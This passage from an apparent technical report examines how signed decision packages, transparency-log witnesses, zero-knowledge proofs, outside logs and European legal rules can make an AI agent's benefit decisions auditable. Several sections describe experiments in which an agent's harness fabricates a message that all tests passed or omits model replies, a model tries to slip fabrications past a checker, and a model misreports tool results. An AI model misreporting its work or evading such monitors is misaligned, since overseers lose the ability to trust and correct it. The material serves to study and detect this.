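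The operator can also keep two histories. Both start with the package for 310. The authority shows the claimant's tribunal a version in which the second package awards 546, and shows its financial auditor a version in which it awards 646, while somebody keeps the difference. Each tree has a correctly signed root and valid inclusion proofs, and each can grow for years with valid consistency proofs. If the tribunal and the auditor compared their signed checkpoints, they would find two of the same size with different roots, which is clear proof of misconduct, but they have no reason to compare them. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that people must treat each log as a trusted third party until some other mechanism solves it.

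A witness makes the comparison routinely. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out its job:

1. Check the log's signature on the new checkpoint.
2. Check that the consistency proof starts from the last checkpoint that this witness signed for the log.
3. Check the proof itself. If the log has not grown, the two roots must be identical.
4. Save the new checkpoint and return a dated signature.

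A witness that has signed the tree with 546 will refuse the one with 646. It needs to store only one checkpoint per log, so a small computer can watch many logs. Steps 2 to 4 have to happen as a single operation. Otherwise, if two requests overlap, the witness could save the longer log's checkpoint first and then overwrite it with the shorter one's, which would let the operator replace the entries in between.

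Some services only record or timestamp each checkpoint, without comparing it with the previous one. Mih points out that their confirmation shows that a checkpoint existed at a given time, but not that it extends the previous one. Such services would timestamp both of the housing authority's histories.

One witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but a fork can go undetected if the tribunal and the auditor rely on different witnesses. The usual solution is to require signatures from N witnesses out of a fixed list of M. Any two groups of N then share at least 2N − M members, and an honest witness in both groups would refuse to sign the second history. The authority would have to corrupt at least five witnesses if 10 out of 15 must sign, but possibly only one if 8 must. This works only if the tribunal and the auditor use the same list.

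Public networks of witnesses are still small. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, reports 15 purpose-built devices with custodians around the world, but counts them as a single source of reputation because one team, TrustFabric, is behind all of them. In spring 2026 the team was still preparing its production service, according to transparency.dev. The protocol also does not settle how monitors, the people who read a log's contents, can be sure they see the same version as everyone else.

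Witnesses do not look at the packages. If the authority loses the package for 546, a witness that received only checkpoints cannot supply a copy. A witness also cannot tell whether the authority keeps a second log under another name, or whether the first log contains every determination.

### Two worlds with the same signatures

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no amount of signing can close this last gap. The proof is short and uses no cryptography.

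An auditor is checking the claim that every determination benefit-decider made in March fell within its certificate, which covers awards of up to 700 but not refusals. The auditor applies a rule to the evidence that returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

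Now imagine two possible histories of March:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Awarded 310, 546, 415 and 688 | Made the same four awards, and also refused a fifth claimant |
| What the log contains | Four signed packages | The same four signed packages |
| Signatures, chain, witnessed root | All valid | All valid, and identical |
| The claim | True | False |

The auditor reads the same bytes in both worlds, so the rule must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

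The same argument applies to any history in which the claim is true, not just to these four awards. Adding one violation that the agent's operator never records leaves the evidence unchanged, so a sound rule that uses only the operator's records can never return "supported". Longer keys, more frequent checkpoints and more witnesses make no difference, because they all protect records, and World 2 differs from World 1 by something that was never recorded.

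Zhao's model assumes that the operator may leave out actions but never invents them. The result would still hold if the operator could also invent actions, because the auditor would then have more possible histories to tell apart.

Serial numbers on the packages would expose a missing refusal only if somebody other than the authority assigned them before the authority knew the outcome. Otherwise, a refusal that never enters the system uses no number and leaves no gap. If an independent post room numbered every application, the fifth claimant's application would have a number but no decision.

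Disproving the claim is easier than supporting it, because a single genuine refusal by the agent contradicts it even if other records are missing. If the violation is the absence of something, such as an official's approval, the auditor also needs to know that the file of approvals is complete, since an approval missing from a damaged file may still have existed.

### A record that every decision must reach

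Zhao proposes a second record that the operator neither writes nor controls and that every relevant action must reach. In Zhao's teaching example, an AI agent emails documents for a firm. The agent's log is correctly signed and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four. The gateway's record shows whether three or four were sent, which the agent's log alone cannot establish. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a chained log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while an outside log exposed all of them.

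For housing awards, the bank that pays the claimants could supply such a record. The auditor would match it with the packages to find any payment without a package, which suggests an unrecorded determination, and any award package for which no payment was made.

Refusals produce no payment, so they need a different record. The independent post room's records would reveal a refused application that had no package, and the records of a separate mailing service that sends all decision letters would reveal a letter without one. The suitable record depends on the claim the auditor wants to test.

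The second record supports a claim of completeness only if no action can bypass it. If officials can pay emergency benefits in cash, the bank's records don't cover them. The party that writes the record must also be accurate and outside the authority's control, and its records must cover the whole period. Even then, an extra entry may not show who acted. In Zhao's example, a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account, so the gateway's record shows that somebody sent it but not that the agent did. Each housing payment should therefore identify the service that ordered it.

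A stricter arrangement makes an unrecorded action ineffective. Certificate Transparency aims to do this. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that is missing from the logs, which would force issuers to log them all. The bank could likewise refuse to pay an award unless the order came with an inclusion proof and enough witness signatures. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* applies the same idea to AI agents by requiring them to go through a hub for designated actions, which they have no power to carry out themselves. The hub checks the evidence, records the decision, and either acts or issues a narrow permission. This covers only designated actions, and if the housing authority ran the hub, the two-worlds argument would also apply to the hub's log.

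### Proving that the outcome follows from the rules

A reviewer needs both the rules and the facts to rerun a decision. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2016) presents a method for cases in which she is not allowed to see them. The goal is "procedural regularity", meaning that an authority announces its rule in advance and applies the same rule in every case.

The method starts with a commitment, in which the authority publishes a salted digest of a file. The digest reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, and the authority cannot later present a different file as the one it committed to.

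The authority makes three commitments: A to the rules, B to the facts of the case and C to the outcome. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rules in A to the facts in B gives the outcome in C. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rules, the facts or the outcome. If the claimant appeals, a court can order the authority to reveal all three and can then check them against the commitments.

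A zero-knowledge proof has three properties. An honest prover can always convince the checker, a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of proving something false, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. To make one, a program first turns the calculation into equations. For an income x above 1,000, a rent r and a payment p, the housing rule becomes:

10p = 7r − 2(x − 1,000)

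The claimant's figures satisfy the equation, since 5,460 = 6,300 − 840. With a payment of 646, the left side would be 6,460. Further equations require that x is at least 1,000 and that x and r are the numbers inside commitment B.

Many proof systems then pack all the equations into polynomials and test them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is about a million (2^20) and the random point is chosen from about 2^255 possibilities, a false statement passes the test with probability at most 2^20 / 2^255 = 2^−235. Extra random terms hide the claimant's figures.

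Unlike signatures, such proofs let anyone confirm that the authority used one set of rules for all its claimants, without seeing anybody's income, because every decision is checked against the same commitment A. The date of the commitment also matters. *Accountable Algorithms* gives the example of a corrupt tax authority that picks the people it wants to audit, guesses what their returns will contain, and writes selection rules to fit. Requiring the authority to publish its commitment long before the returns arrive makes this much harder.

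If the housing authority inspects a random 2% of claims, its software can derive every choice from one starting number, the seed, so that others can repeat the selection. But the authority could try thousands of seeds and keep one that selects claimants it dislikes. Kroll and colleagues suggest creating the seed by combining a number that the authority committed to in advance with numbers from outsiders, possibly including the claimants.

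With a commitment alone, the authority could publish a meaningless value, or destroy the random number needed to open a genuine one. A court would know that something was wrong, but not what the commitment should have contained. A proof made on the day of the decision shows that the authority could open the commitments at that time, although it could still lose or destroy the contents later.

The same techniques could support rules that stay secret permanently. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes public audits of records whose contents and governing rules remain hidden, for example when a government seeks access to encrypted data. For benefits decisions, this would be a poor substitute for publishing the rules, because a claimant could confirm that the authority had applied its secret rule to her correctly but couldn't argue that the rule was unlawful.

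### The cost of a proof

The most compact systems produce proofs of around 200 bytes, which a computer can check in a few milliseconds. Some of these systems need a setup step that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, so the housing authority should not run that step alone.

Most of the computing goes into making the proof. As a rule of thumb, this takes thousands of times as much computing as running the program, and often far more. At ten thousand times, proving one second of ordinary computing takes almost three hours of computing.

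The housing rule is so small that this hardly matters. It needs perhaps a few hundred equations, and checking a single block of SHA-256 inside the proof adds about 25,000. Even so, an ordinary computer should finish in seconds. Proving a decision about a real benefit with hundreds of conditions is also feasible, although somebody would have to translate the rules into a form the proof system accepts and test the translation. Proving the output of a language model that reads a payslip is much harder, because the model performs billions of multiplications for each word it produces.

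*Governing Actions, Not Agents* allows either a zero-knowledge proof or a hardware attestation that approved code ran. Attestation usually takes far less computation, but the reader has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The claimant's own appeal requires neither, because the tribunal can rerun the published rules.

### True inputs and lawful rules

A zero-knowledge proof for the payment of 546 shows that the amount follows from the recorded income of 1,420, but the proof would be equally valid if the claimant had really earned 1,240. An authority that wanted to pay 646 could record a rent of 1,000 and an income of 1,270, for which the rules give 646, and produce a valid proof. The proof also does not show that the rules are lawful, because an authority whose code misstates the statute can still prove that it applied that code correctly to every claimant.

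The two-worlds argument applies here as well. A refusal with no commitment and no proof leaves all the other proofs valid.

The authority can make its inputs more trustworthy by getting each fact from the body that holds it. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, the hub gives every request a random identifier, and each outside source signs its answer together with that identifier and an expiry time. The tax office would sign the income figure for this claim, so the authority could not attach last year's statement or another person's. A zero-knowledge proof could also check the tax office's signature, which would let an outsider confirm that 546 is based on a genuine tax office figure without learning the figure.

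This protects the claimant from an authority that invents incomes. But if her employer reported 1,420 by mistake, the tax office would sign the wrong figure in good faith, and the proof would still be valid.

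## Experiments: what signing costs and which tampering it detects

Several research projects have timed the steps in producing a signed record, or tampered with such records to see what a checker detects. The cryptography takes little time, but saving a record so that it survives a power cut takes much longer. Whether a checker detects a false record depends mostly on who wrote the record.

### The cost of a signature

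*Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents, reports about 102 microseconds (millionths of a second) to make a signature and 89 to check one. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for each agent action hashed and chained. A call to a language model over a network takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, so a clerk waiting for benefit-decider would not notice either delay.

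*AuditWeave* (2026) found that recording events with integrity protection took 93 times as long as plain recording, but one processor core still handled about 44,600 events a second.

Signing in batches is even faster. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) puts 256 records into a Merkle tree and signs only the root, which reduces the total time to 0.27 microseconds per record. The housing authority could do the same, but no package would have a signature until its batch was complete.

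### Waiting for the disk

When a program saves a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory and writes it to disk a little later. *Authenticated Workflows* writes its audit log this way, in the background, so its timings leave out the wait for the disk. Beshane (2026) measured that wait in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*.

Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, checks a request against a policy, writes a record of the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt includes a field for whether the record had reached the disk. Beshane tested four modes with three numbers of parallel workers and three request sizes, and repeated each combination 20 times. This made 720 runs of 1,000 timed requests each, all on one Apple M4 Pro computer. With four workers and requests of 2,048 bytes, the medians were:

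| What happens before the reply | Wait | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1.7 million |
| Record signed and left in memory | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Record forced to disk | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Record and file details forced to disk | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

Much of the 16 milliseconds is queueing. The prototype numbers its records in one unbroken series, so it can write only one at a time. The wait rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight, while the rate stayed near 243 records a second. A disk write therefore takes about 4 milliseconds. Building, signing and buffering a record takes about 32 microseconds with one worker, so a faster signature scheme would hardly help. Databases often force many records to disk in one operation and then reply to all the callers together. Beshane's prototype does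 not, and an authority that did could probably write records much faster.

The alternative is to reply first and save later. Suppose the benefit software orders the payment of 546, and the power fails before the operating system has written the package to disk. The claimant has her money and perhaps a letter, but the authority has no package. The log on disk ends at the previous complete record, so nothing looks wrong, and after the restart the next decision can take the lost package's number. Only a copy elsewhere, such as a signed receipt the claimant kept, would reveal the loss. If only the program crashes and the machine stays on, the package isn't lost, because the operating system still holds the data and can write it.

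Forcing records to disk doesn't protect them if the disk fails, so the authority still needs a second copy. If a write fails, Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests to avoid leaving a gap in the series. In a benefit office, that would hold up every claim until somebody fixed the machine.

The later steps were quick. Sealing 100,000 records in a signed Merkle tree took 97 milliseconds. Checking that one record was in the tree took 4 microseconds, and checking the tree's signature took 26 microseconds. After a restart, the prototype read and validated 100,000 records in just under a second.

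Beshane's paper replaces an earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI whose reported performance the released prototype did not match. The earlier design was advertised as having zero-knowledge proofs, but its proof circuit was a dummy. Speed figures can also mislead because a fast logger may be dropping entries, so *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) measures entry loss under heavy load separately from speed.

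### One million decisions a year

An agency that makes a million decisions a year, over 250 working days of eight hours, makes one every 7.2 seconds. At the rates Beshane measured, the whole year's work would take:

| Task for one million packages | Measured rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and force each one to disk | about 242 a second | 69 minutes |
| Sign and leave in memory | 27,193 a second | 37 seconds |
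| Seal in ten Merkle trees | 97 milliseconds per tree | 1 second |
| Check every signature and inclusion proof | 30 microseconds each | 30 seconds |

The system can also handle busy periods. If a tenth of the year's decisions fell in a single hour, the agency would need to sign 28 a second, about 11% of the slowest mode's capacity. It could recalculate every award overnight after a change in rates and still force each package to disk.

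At 512 bytes each, a million records a year take up half a gigabyte. A full package with certificates and a timestamp might take up 10 kilobytes, or 10 gigabytes a year, and quantum-resistant signatures would add a few kilobytes to each package. Scanned payslips would take up far more space, about a terabyte a year at one megabyte per case.

The agency could request a trusted timestamp for every package, or for one Merkle root an hour, which would take 8,760 timestamps a year. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish their roots on a public blockchain. With one root for every 100 records, they measured a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 records, which would come to $23 a year for this agency.

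One ordinary computer could therefore handle the signing, with a second as a spare. The estimate leaves out network delays and backups, and a separate device that protects the signing key may be slower than the processor in Beshane's test. Even if the real system were ten times slower, it would still have plenty of capacity.

### When the log's own writer makes the false entry

Tests of tamper detection often detect every alteration. *Proof of Execution* (2026) replaced, reordered and deleted events in 10,000 trials, and its checker rejected every altered trace. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected all their edits, deletions, reorderings and forks, and *Agent-Native Telemetry* detected all 500 of its alterations. These results show little more than that the programs work. *Proof of Execution* describes the rejections as "by construction", since any alteration changes the digest, so running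 such a test 10,000 times adds little to running it ten times. *Agent-Native Telemetry* still needed separately signed checkpoints to detect that the end of a log had been cut off.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative experiment, the one Zhao cites for the 28 planted omissions and fabrications. The researchers inserted the falsehoods while the program was writing its log, instead of altering the log later.

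The researchers used aider, a programming assistant. Its *harness* is the ordinary software that passes messages between the language model and its tools and also writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain over this log, then changed the harness so that it wrote a false log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph, which the model had never produced, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it over the false log.

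Outside the harness, a proxy stored every message to and from the model, and a monitor recorded the processes that ran and the files that changed. A short program compared this outside log with the harness's own. A message that appeared only in the outside log was an omission, and text that appeared only in the harness's log was a fabrication. The comparison found all 28. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the runs with the harness able to reach the network only through the proxy.

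The chain failed because it had nothing to compare the log with. The benefit software could likewise record that the model read 1,420 off the payslip when the model had returned 1,240. The package would still have a valid signature, and only a proxy's copy would contain 1,240.

Dai and colleagues went on to harder tests of the outside log:

- On 115 altered records from runs for which they had not written the comparison rules, the method found 109 of the alterations. It also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records under the exceptions they had named in advance. After they added more exceptions, it flagged one.
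- They then fixed all the rules before making 84 new runs with another company's model. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.
- A language model that knew the rules tried to slip in 100 fabrications. All 65 with new wording failed, and all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the log succeeded. A one-line repair after the first round of 50 would have stopped every attempt in the second.

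The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, another programming assistant. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent's records omitted some of the model's tool calls. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for keeping a second log. Three people read each record, and their majority vote flagged 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. The best language model flagged about half of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones.

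The proxy added only about a millisecond to each call. However, all the runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever runs the outside log is honest. The researchers could test that assumption in one set of runs because the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls. These matched the proxy's copies exactly. If the housing authority ran both the benefit software and the proxy, a claimant would need a similar third copy to make the same check.

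Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested something close to the unapproved update of 10 March. They replaced an agent's language model but kept its key and certificate. Every substitution succeeded until they added a check that compared the running model with the approved one, after which all of them failed. All their checks together took about 174 microseconds per request. This was a simulation in which a single program made the comparison, so it does not show that an outsider could rely on what a dishonest operator reports about its model.

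### Receipts for what a tool returned

A language model can also misreport the information it receives. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) tests a way to catch this. When the model calls a tool, such as a search of the tax office's records, the surrounding software runs it and creates a receipt containing the tool's name, digests of the input and output, the number of results and some key facts. The software authenticates the receipt with an HMAC key that the model does not have. The model then writes its answer, citing a receipt for each claim, and a checker compares each claim with its receipt.

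Basu wrote 1,800 scenarios in four languages, planted an error in 1,200 of them and left 600 clean. Each kind of error appeared 200 times:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a name or a price | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
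| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports 91% detection overall, false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and 12 milliseconds of extra time. The 91% does not match the table, because the six rates there average 87% with equal numbers of each error. The comparison method that asks the model twice and looks for differences had 45% detection, 12% false alarms and a delay of three to five seconds.

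The receipt also has a gap, because the formula for its authentication code leaves out the number of results and the key facts. Basu nevertheless writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the code. Someone who could edit the receipt could change an income from 1,240 to 1,420 without affecting the code. A reviewer would notice only if she had the tool's full output, whose digest the code does cover.

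False alarms would take up far more of an agency's time than the cryptography. Suppose that 1% of its million decisions contain such an error. At Basu's overall rates, the checker would catch 9,100 of the 10,000 errors and raise 39,600 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five would be real. If an official spent ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 8,100 hours, or a year's work for four people. A computer would take 69 minutes to sign all the packages and force them to disk.

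### Receipts signed by the receiving service

In Basu's design, the agent's own software makes the receipts, so they don't protect against a dishonest operator. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the receiving service signs them instead. For the housing award, the bank would sign a receipt for the payment order, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log.

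On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28, over ten runs of 1,000 receipts. Each receipt was 467 bytes. Figuera replaced the public log with a stand-in inside the same program, so these times exclude the delay of a real log.

The experiment measured only speed. Figuera acknowledges that nobody can detect when a service doesn't issue a receipt, and that a log operator could return only ten of twenty matching receipts and still pass every check. No services had adopted the scheme at the time of the paper. The claimant would also depend on the housing authority, which owns the agent, to decrypt the receipts and show them to her.

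### Whether independent programs agree

The reviewer in 2031 will probably use different software from the authority's, so a format is useful only if programs written by different people interpret it the same way. Abak reports two attempts by outsiders to implement AIREP, each of a different version.

Emek Can Doğru wrote a program that produces version 0.1.2 records, and both of the project's own verifiers accepted its output on the first attempt. Joel Hillier of Certisyn wrote the version 0.2 verifier, which matched the expected results in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was a record with a revoked signing key. The expected results listed its signature check as passed, but Hillier's verifier had already rejected the key and reported the check as not run. The record does not count as authenticated under either result. Hillier's test was not blind, because the expected results came with the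 test cases.

The project's own Python and Node verifiers also agree with each other, but this is weaker evidence because the same person maintains both and could have made the same mistake twice. Abak did not measure speed, storage growth or what happens when several programs write at once.

Apart from these two attempts, the results in this section come from the people who designed the systems, mostly on a single machine or with errors they planted. The timings are fairly believable, since several teams got similar figures and the agency's load is so small. The detection rates are less certain, because real mistakes and fraud may differ from planted errors.

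*Mandato* proposes two tests, neither of which had been run when the paper appeared. The first would deliberately restart the proxy and interrupt the decision service, then count how many actions still have a record, treating any missing record as a defect. The second would time an independent check of a log with a million records.

None of these experiments follows a real dispute. A benefit authority could start with a few hundred closed appeals, build packages from their files, and give them to reviewers who do not know the outcomes. The reviewers could then report how often a package would have settled the case, and how often the dispute was about an error in the evidence, such as a wrong payslip, that a signature could not correct.

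## Signed decisions in public administration and in law

Spain and Estonia already put electronic seals on documents and messages that no official has looked at. Their laws and technical documents show which parts of a decision package are in routine government use.

### Spain: an answerable body and a seal

Spain's Law 40/2015 applies to any act that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, and without a public employee's direct involvement. Article 41, as printed in the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales (2015), requires the authority to decide in advance which body specifies, programs, maintains and supervises the system and, where appropriate, audits its source code. The authority must also name the body that answers for the act if someone challenges it.

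Article 42 allows two ways to sign. The first is an electronic seal, a digital signature by an organisation instead of a person. The seal needs a certificate that meets the standard for electronic signatures. The second is a "secure verification code" printed on the document. Anyone who receives the document can type the code into the authority's website and see the stored original.

Ministerio de Asuntos Exteriores, Unión Europea y Cooperación's *Resolución de 4 de agosto de 2021, de la Subsecretaría* (2021) lists what the Spanish Foreign Ministry's software may seal, including receipts, civil register certificates and documents in VAT refund cases. The undersecretary's office answers challenges over the use of the seal. The IT department programs, maintains and audits the ministry's own systems, and its head is also responsible for keeping the keys safe. An applicant can therefore find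 out which office to complain to, but the people who could alter the program also look after the key that would make its output look genuine.

Ministerio de Justicia's *Resolución de 6 de julio de 2023, de la Subsecretaría* (2023), which covers only certified copies, defines a 30-character verification code made up of the letters JUS, three characters for the computer system, a serial number mixed with 56 random bits, and a checksum that catches typing mistakes. The code serves as a hard-to-guess address and, unlike a signature, isn't calculated from the document, so changing the document doesn't change the code.

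If the housing authority had printed such a code on the letter awarding 546, and an administrator had later replaced the stored letter with one for 646, the code would bring up the new letter without warning. The claimant's paper copy would show 546 and the website would show 646, and she could not tell from the code which came first. If she had a sealed file instead, she could check it on her own computer, even after the authority had deleted its copy.

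The Justice Ministry's codes normally work for five years from their creation, so a code created on 14 March 2026 could stop working on 14 March 2031, possibly before the claimant's hearing. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Resolución de 23 de octubre de 2024, de la Subsecretaría* (2024) gives the codes of Spain's tax tribunals a longer life, until at least five years after the procedure ends. If a document is no longer online after that, the website must show how to get it or identify the decision that authorised its destruction.

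The tribunals' codes have 16 random characters from a set of 32, which gives 2^80 possibilities, too many for anyone to guess one. The bigger weakness is that the tribunals hear disputes about tax, and the IT department of the national tax agency operates the machines that generate and check their codes. A taxpayer in a dispute with the agency has to rely on the agency's own computers to confirm what the tribunal wrote.

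### Estonia: signed messages between agencies

X-Road is open-source software that lets organisations query each other's databases over the internet. Estonian public bodies must use it to exchange data with the state's databases, and companies may join, according to the Information System Authority's *Relevant National Regulation for the Execution of Trust Federation* (2017). An earlier regulation, Riigi Teataja's *Infosüsteemide andmevahetuskiht* (2008), already defined X-Road partly by the evidential value of the exchanges.

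Suppose the housing authority were Estonian and asked the tax office for the claimant's income. Under the security architecture that X-Road (2019) describes, the exchange would go like this:

1. The benefit software passes its request to the authority's security server, a gateway between its own network and the internet.
2. This server signs the request with the housing authority's key and sends it to the tax office's security server.
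3. The tax office's server checks the sender's certificate and whether the tax office allows this authority to use the service.
4. It sends back the income figure, signed with the tax office's key.
5. Both servers log the signed messages and have them timestamped.

By default, an X-Road server timestamps its new messages in one batch every minute. Anyone who requests a signed message before it has been timestamped gets an error, according to X-Road's *Signed Document Download and Verification Manual*. If the timestamping authority can't be reached, the server carries on for up to four hours and timestamps the backlog later, according to X-Road's guidance on the service. An agency can skip batching and timestamp every message immediately, but this adds four timestamping operations to each exchange.

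With X-Road, the authority would hold the income figure signed by the tax office, which would also keep its own log. If the authority made two queries, got 1,240 and then 1,420, and deleted the first, that log would still contain both. This is the kind of independent second record that Zhao asks for, although it covers the queries and not the decisions.

The evidence can easily disappear, though. An administrator can turn off the logging of message contents or install the server without the message log. By default, the server removes archived messages from its database after 30 days, and the administrator has to move the archive files to long-term storage. The reviewer in 2031 depends on someone at one of the two agencies having moved them. An undated description from Interoperable Europe adds that X-Road's central server accepts digests of the agencies' logs, which would make it a kind of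 witness, but the security architecture does not mention this feature.

Here is how much of a decision package each system provides:

| | Spanish seal | Spanish verification code | X-Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Those written in the document | Those in the stored document, with no cryptographic link | The data one agency sent another, if content logging is on |
| Rule version | Not required | Not required | Absent |
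| Time | Not required by Articles 41 and 42 | Not required by Articles 41 and 42 | Timestamp, normally within about a minute |
| Service | The sealing body, not the program | A system identifier in the Justice Ministry's codes | The organisation and its security server |
| Agent | None, but a published resolution names the responsible body | Same as for the seal | The end user's identity, if the sender includes it |

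The rule version is missing from all three. With existing cryptography, a Spanish authority could add it by writing "2026.3" and the digest of the rule files into the document before sealing it, and an Estonian authority could seal a separate package that includes the tax office's signed reply.

### What a European court presumes

The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 governs the legal effect of electronic seals and timestamps in every member state. A court may not reject a seal as evidence merely because it is electronic or falls short of the highest class. Only the highest class comes with a presumption:

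| Type | What it needs | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seal | Data attached to a document to show its origin and integrity | Nothing |
| Advanced seal | Identifies its creator, uses a key under the creator's control, and reveals later changes | Nothing |
| Qualified seal | An advanced seal made with a certified device and a qualified certificate | The data are unaltered and come from the named organisation |
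| Qualified timestamp | An accurate clock and a seal or signature from a supervised provider | The date and time are accurate and the data are unaltered |

Small technical choices can therefore decide who bears the burden of proof. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's resolution requires a qualified certificate but does not mention a certified device. If the ministry keeps the key on an ordinary server, the seal is only advanced and the presumption does not apply. Similarly, an agency using X-Road gets qualified seals only if it keeps its keys in special hardware and uses a certificate issuer from the EU's trusted list.

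The presumption shifts the burden of proof from the party relying on a record to the party disputing that it is genuine. The regulation sets no procedure for this, so national rules of evidence determine how much proof a court requires. A challenger could show that the certificate had expired or that its issuer had revoked it before the sealing, in which case the seal was never validly qualified. She could also accept that the seal was qualified and try to prove that a thief had used the key. This would be much harder for a benefit claimant, because the authority would hold most of the evidence about a stolen key.

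The presumption is narrower than the one that hurt defendants in the Horizon cases, where courts assumed the computer had worked correctly. A qualified seal on the housing package would not make a court presume that the claimant earned 1,420 or that rule set 2026.3 was lawful. It would also not help against a second package the authority sealed the same day, because both packages really would come from the authority. The presumption can also help the claimant. If the authority disowned a sealed letter awarding her 582, it would have to disprove its own seal.

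A 2024 revision of eIDAS added qualified electronic ledgers. Courts presume that the records in such a ledger are unaltered and in the right order, but not that the ledger is complete. *Mandato* makes the more modest proposal of putting qualified seals and timestamps on periodic checkpoints of a decision log. The presumption would then cover each checkpoint, but an operator could still suppress an entry before the next one. The paper acknowledges this gap and suggests shorter intervals between checkpoints or a second signer.

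### Logs under the EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically for as long as they are in use. The logged events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor its operation. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Other articles require companies and authorities to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

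Article 12 does not mention signatures, digests, timestamps or outside copies, so a plain text file that the operator can edit could satisfy it. As Zhao notes, the article also leaves open which records would settle a particular claim about a system. *Mandato* argues that the decisive property under Article 12 is that an outsider can verify the log's completeness and integrity. That is a sensible engineering aim, but the article's wording does not require it.

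The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether people are eligible for public benefits. The agent benefit-decider 4.2 reads payslips with a language model and could count as high-risk, although the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that only executes rules written by people is probably not an AI system under the Act, so Article 12 may not apply to purely rule-based decisions, which are the easiest for a reviewer to rerun.

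The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Lawmakers have postponed both dates. According to Zhao, they are now 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. The housing authority's decision of March 2026 would fall outside Article 12 on either timetable, and even if a decision were covered, its logs could be gone long before an appeal five years later.

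### Robodebt: an unlawful rule applied consistently

The Australian government ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Blycha and colleagues cite it as a documented case of automated decisions causing large-scale harm without adequate legal control. The scheme's software took a person's annual income from the tax office and, if the person didn't supply payslips, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year.

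A simplified example shows the problem. A woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she receives a benefit of 550 a fortnight. The benefit falls by half of any income above 150. She reports her income correctly, so she owes nothing. Her annual income is 26,000, which averages 1,000 over 26 fortnights, and the software recalculates:

550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 125

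It concludes that she received 425 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a demand for 5,525.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Social security law based entitlement on a person's income in the relevant fortnights, which an average could not establish. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the scheme went ahead. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people.

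If the department had signed a package for every debt, all the signatures would have been valid. The software applied its rule as designed, and a reviewer who reran it would have got 5,525 each time. But each package would have identified 1,000 as an average rather than a payslip figure, so the recipient's lawyer could have seen the flaw at once. After the government gave up averaging, a search for the rule's digest would have listed the affected debts.

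Signed packages might also have exposed the pattern sooner. From 2017, some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal held that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not take these rulings to a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. If every overturned debt had been linked to the same published rule, and outsiders had been able to see the results, they could have counted how often that rule failed. But the government went ahead despite its own lawyers' warning, so it might well have ignored the count too. Signed packages would probably have shortened Robodebt, but they are less likely to have prevented it.

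The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It called for a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on such a framework from November 2024 to January 2025.

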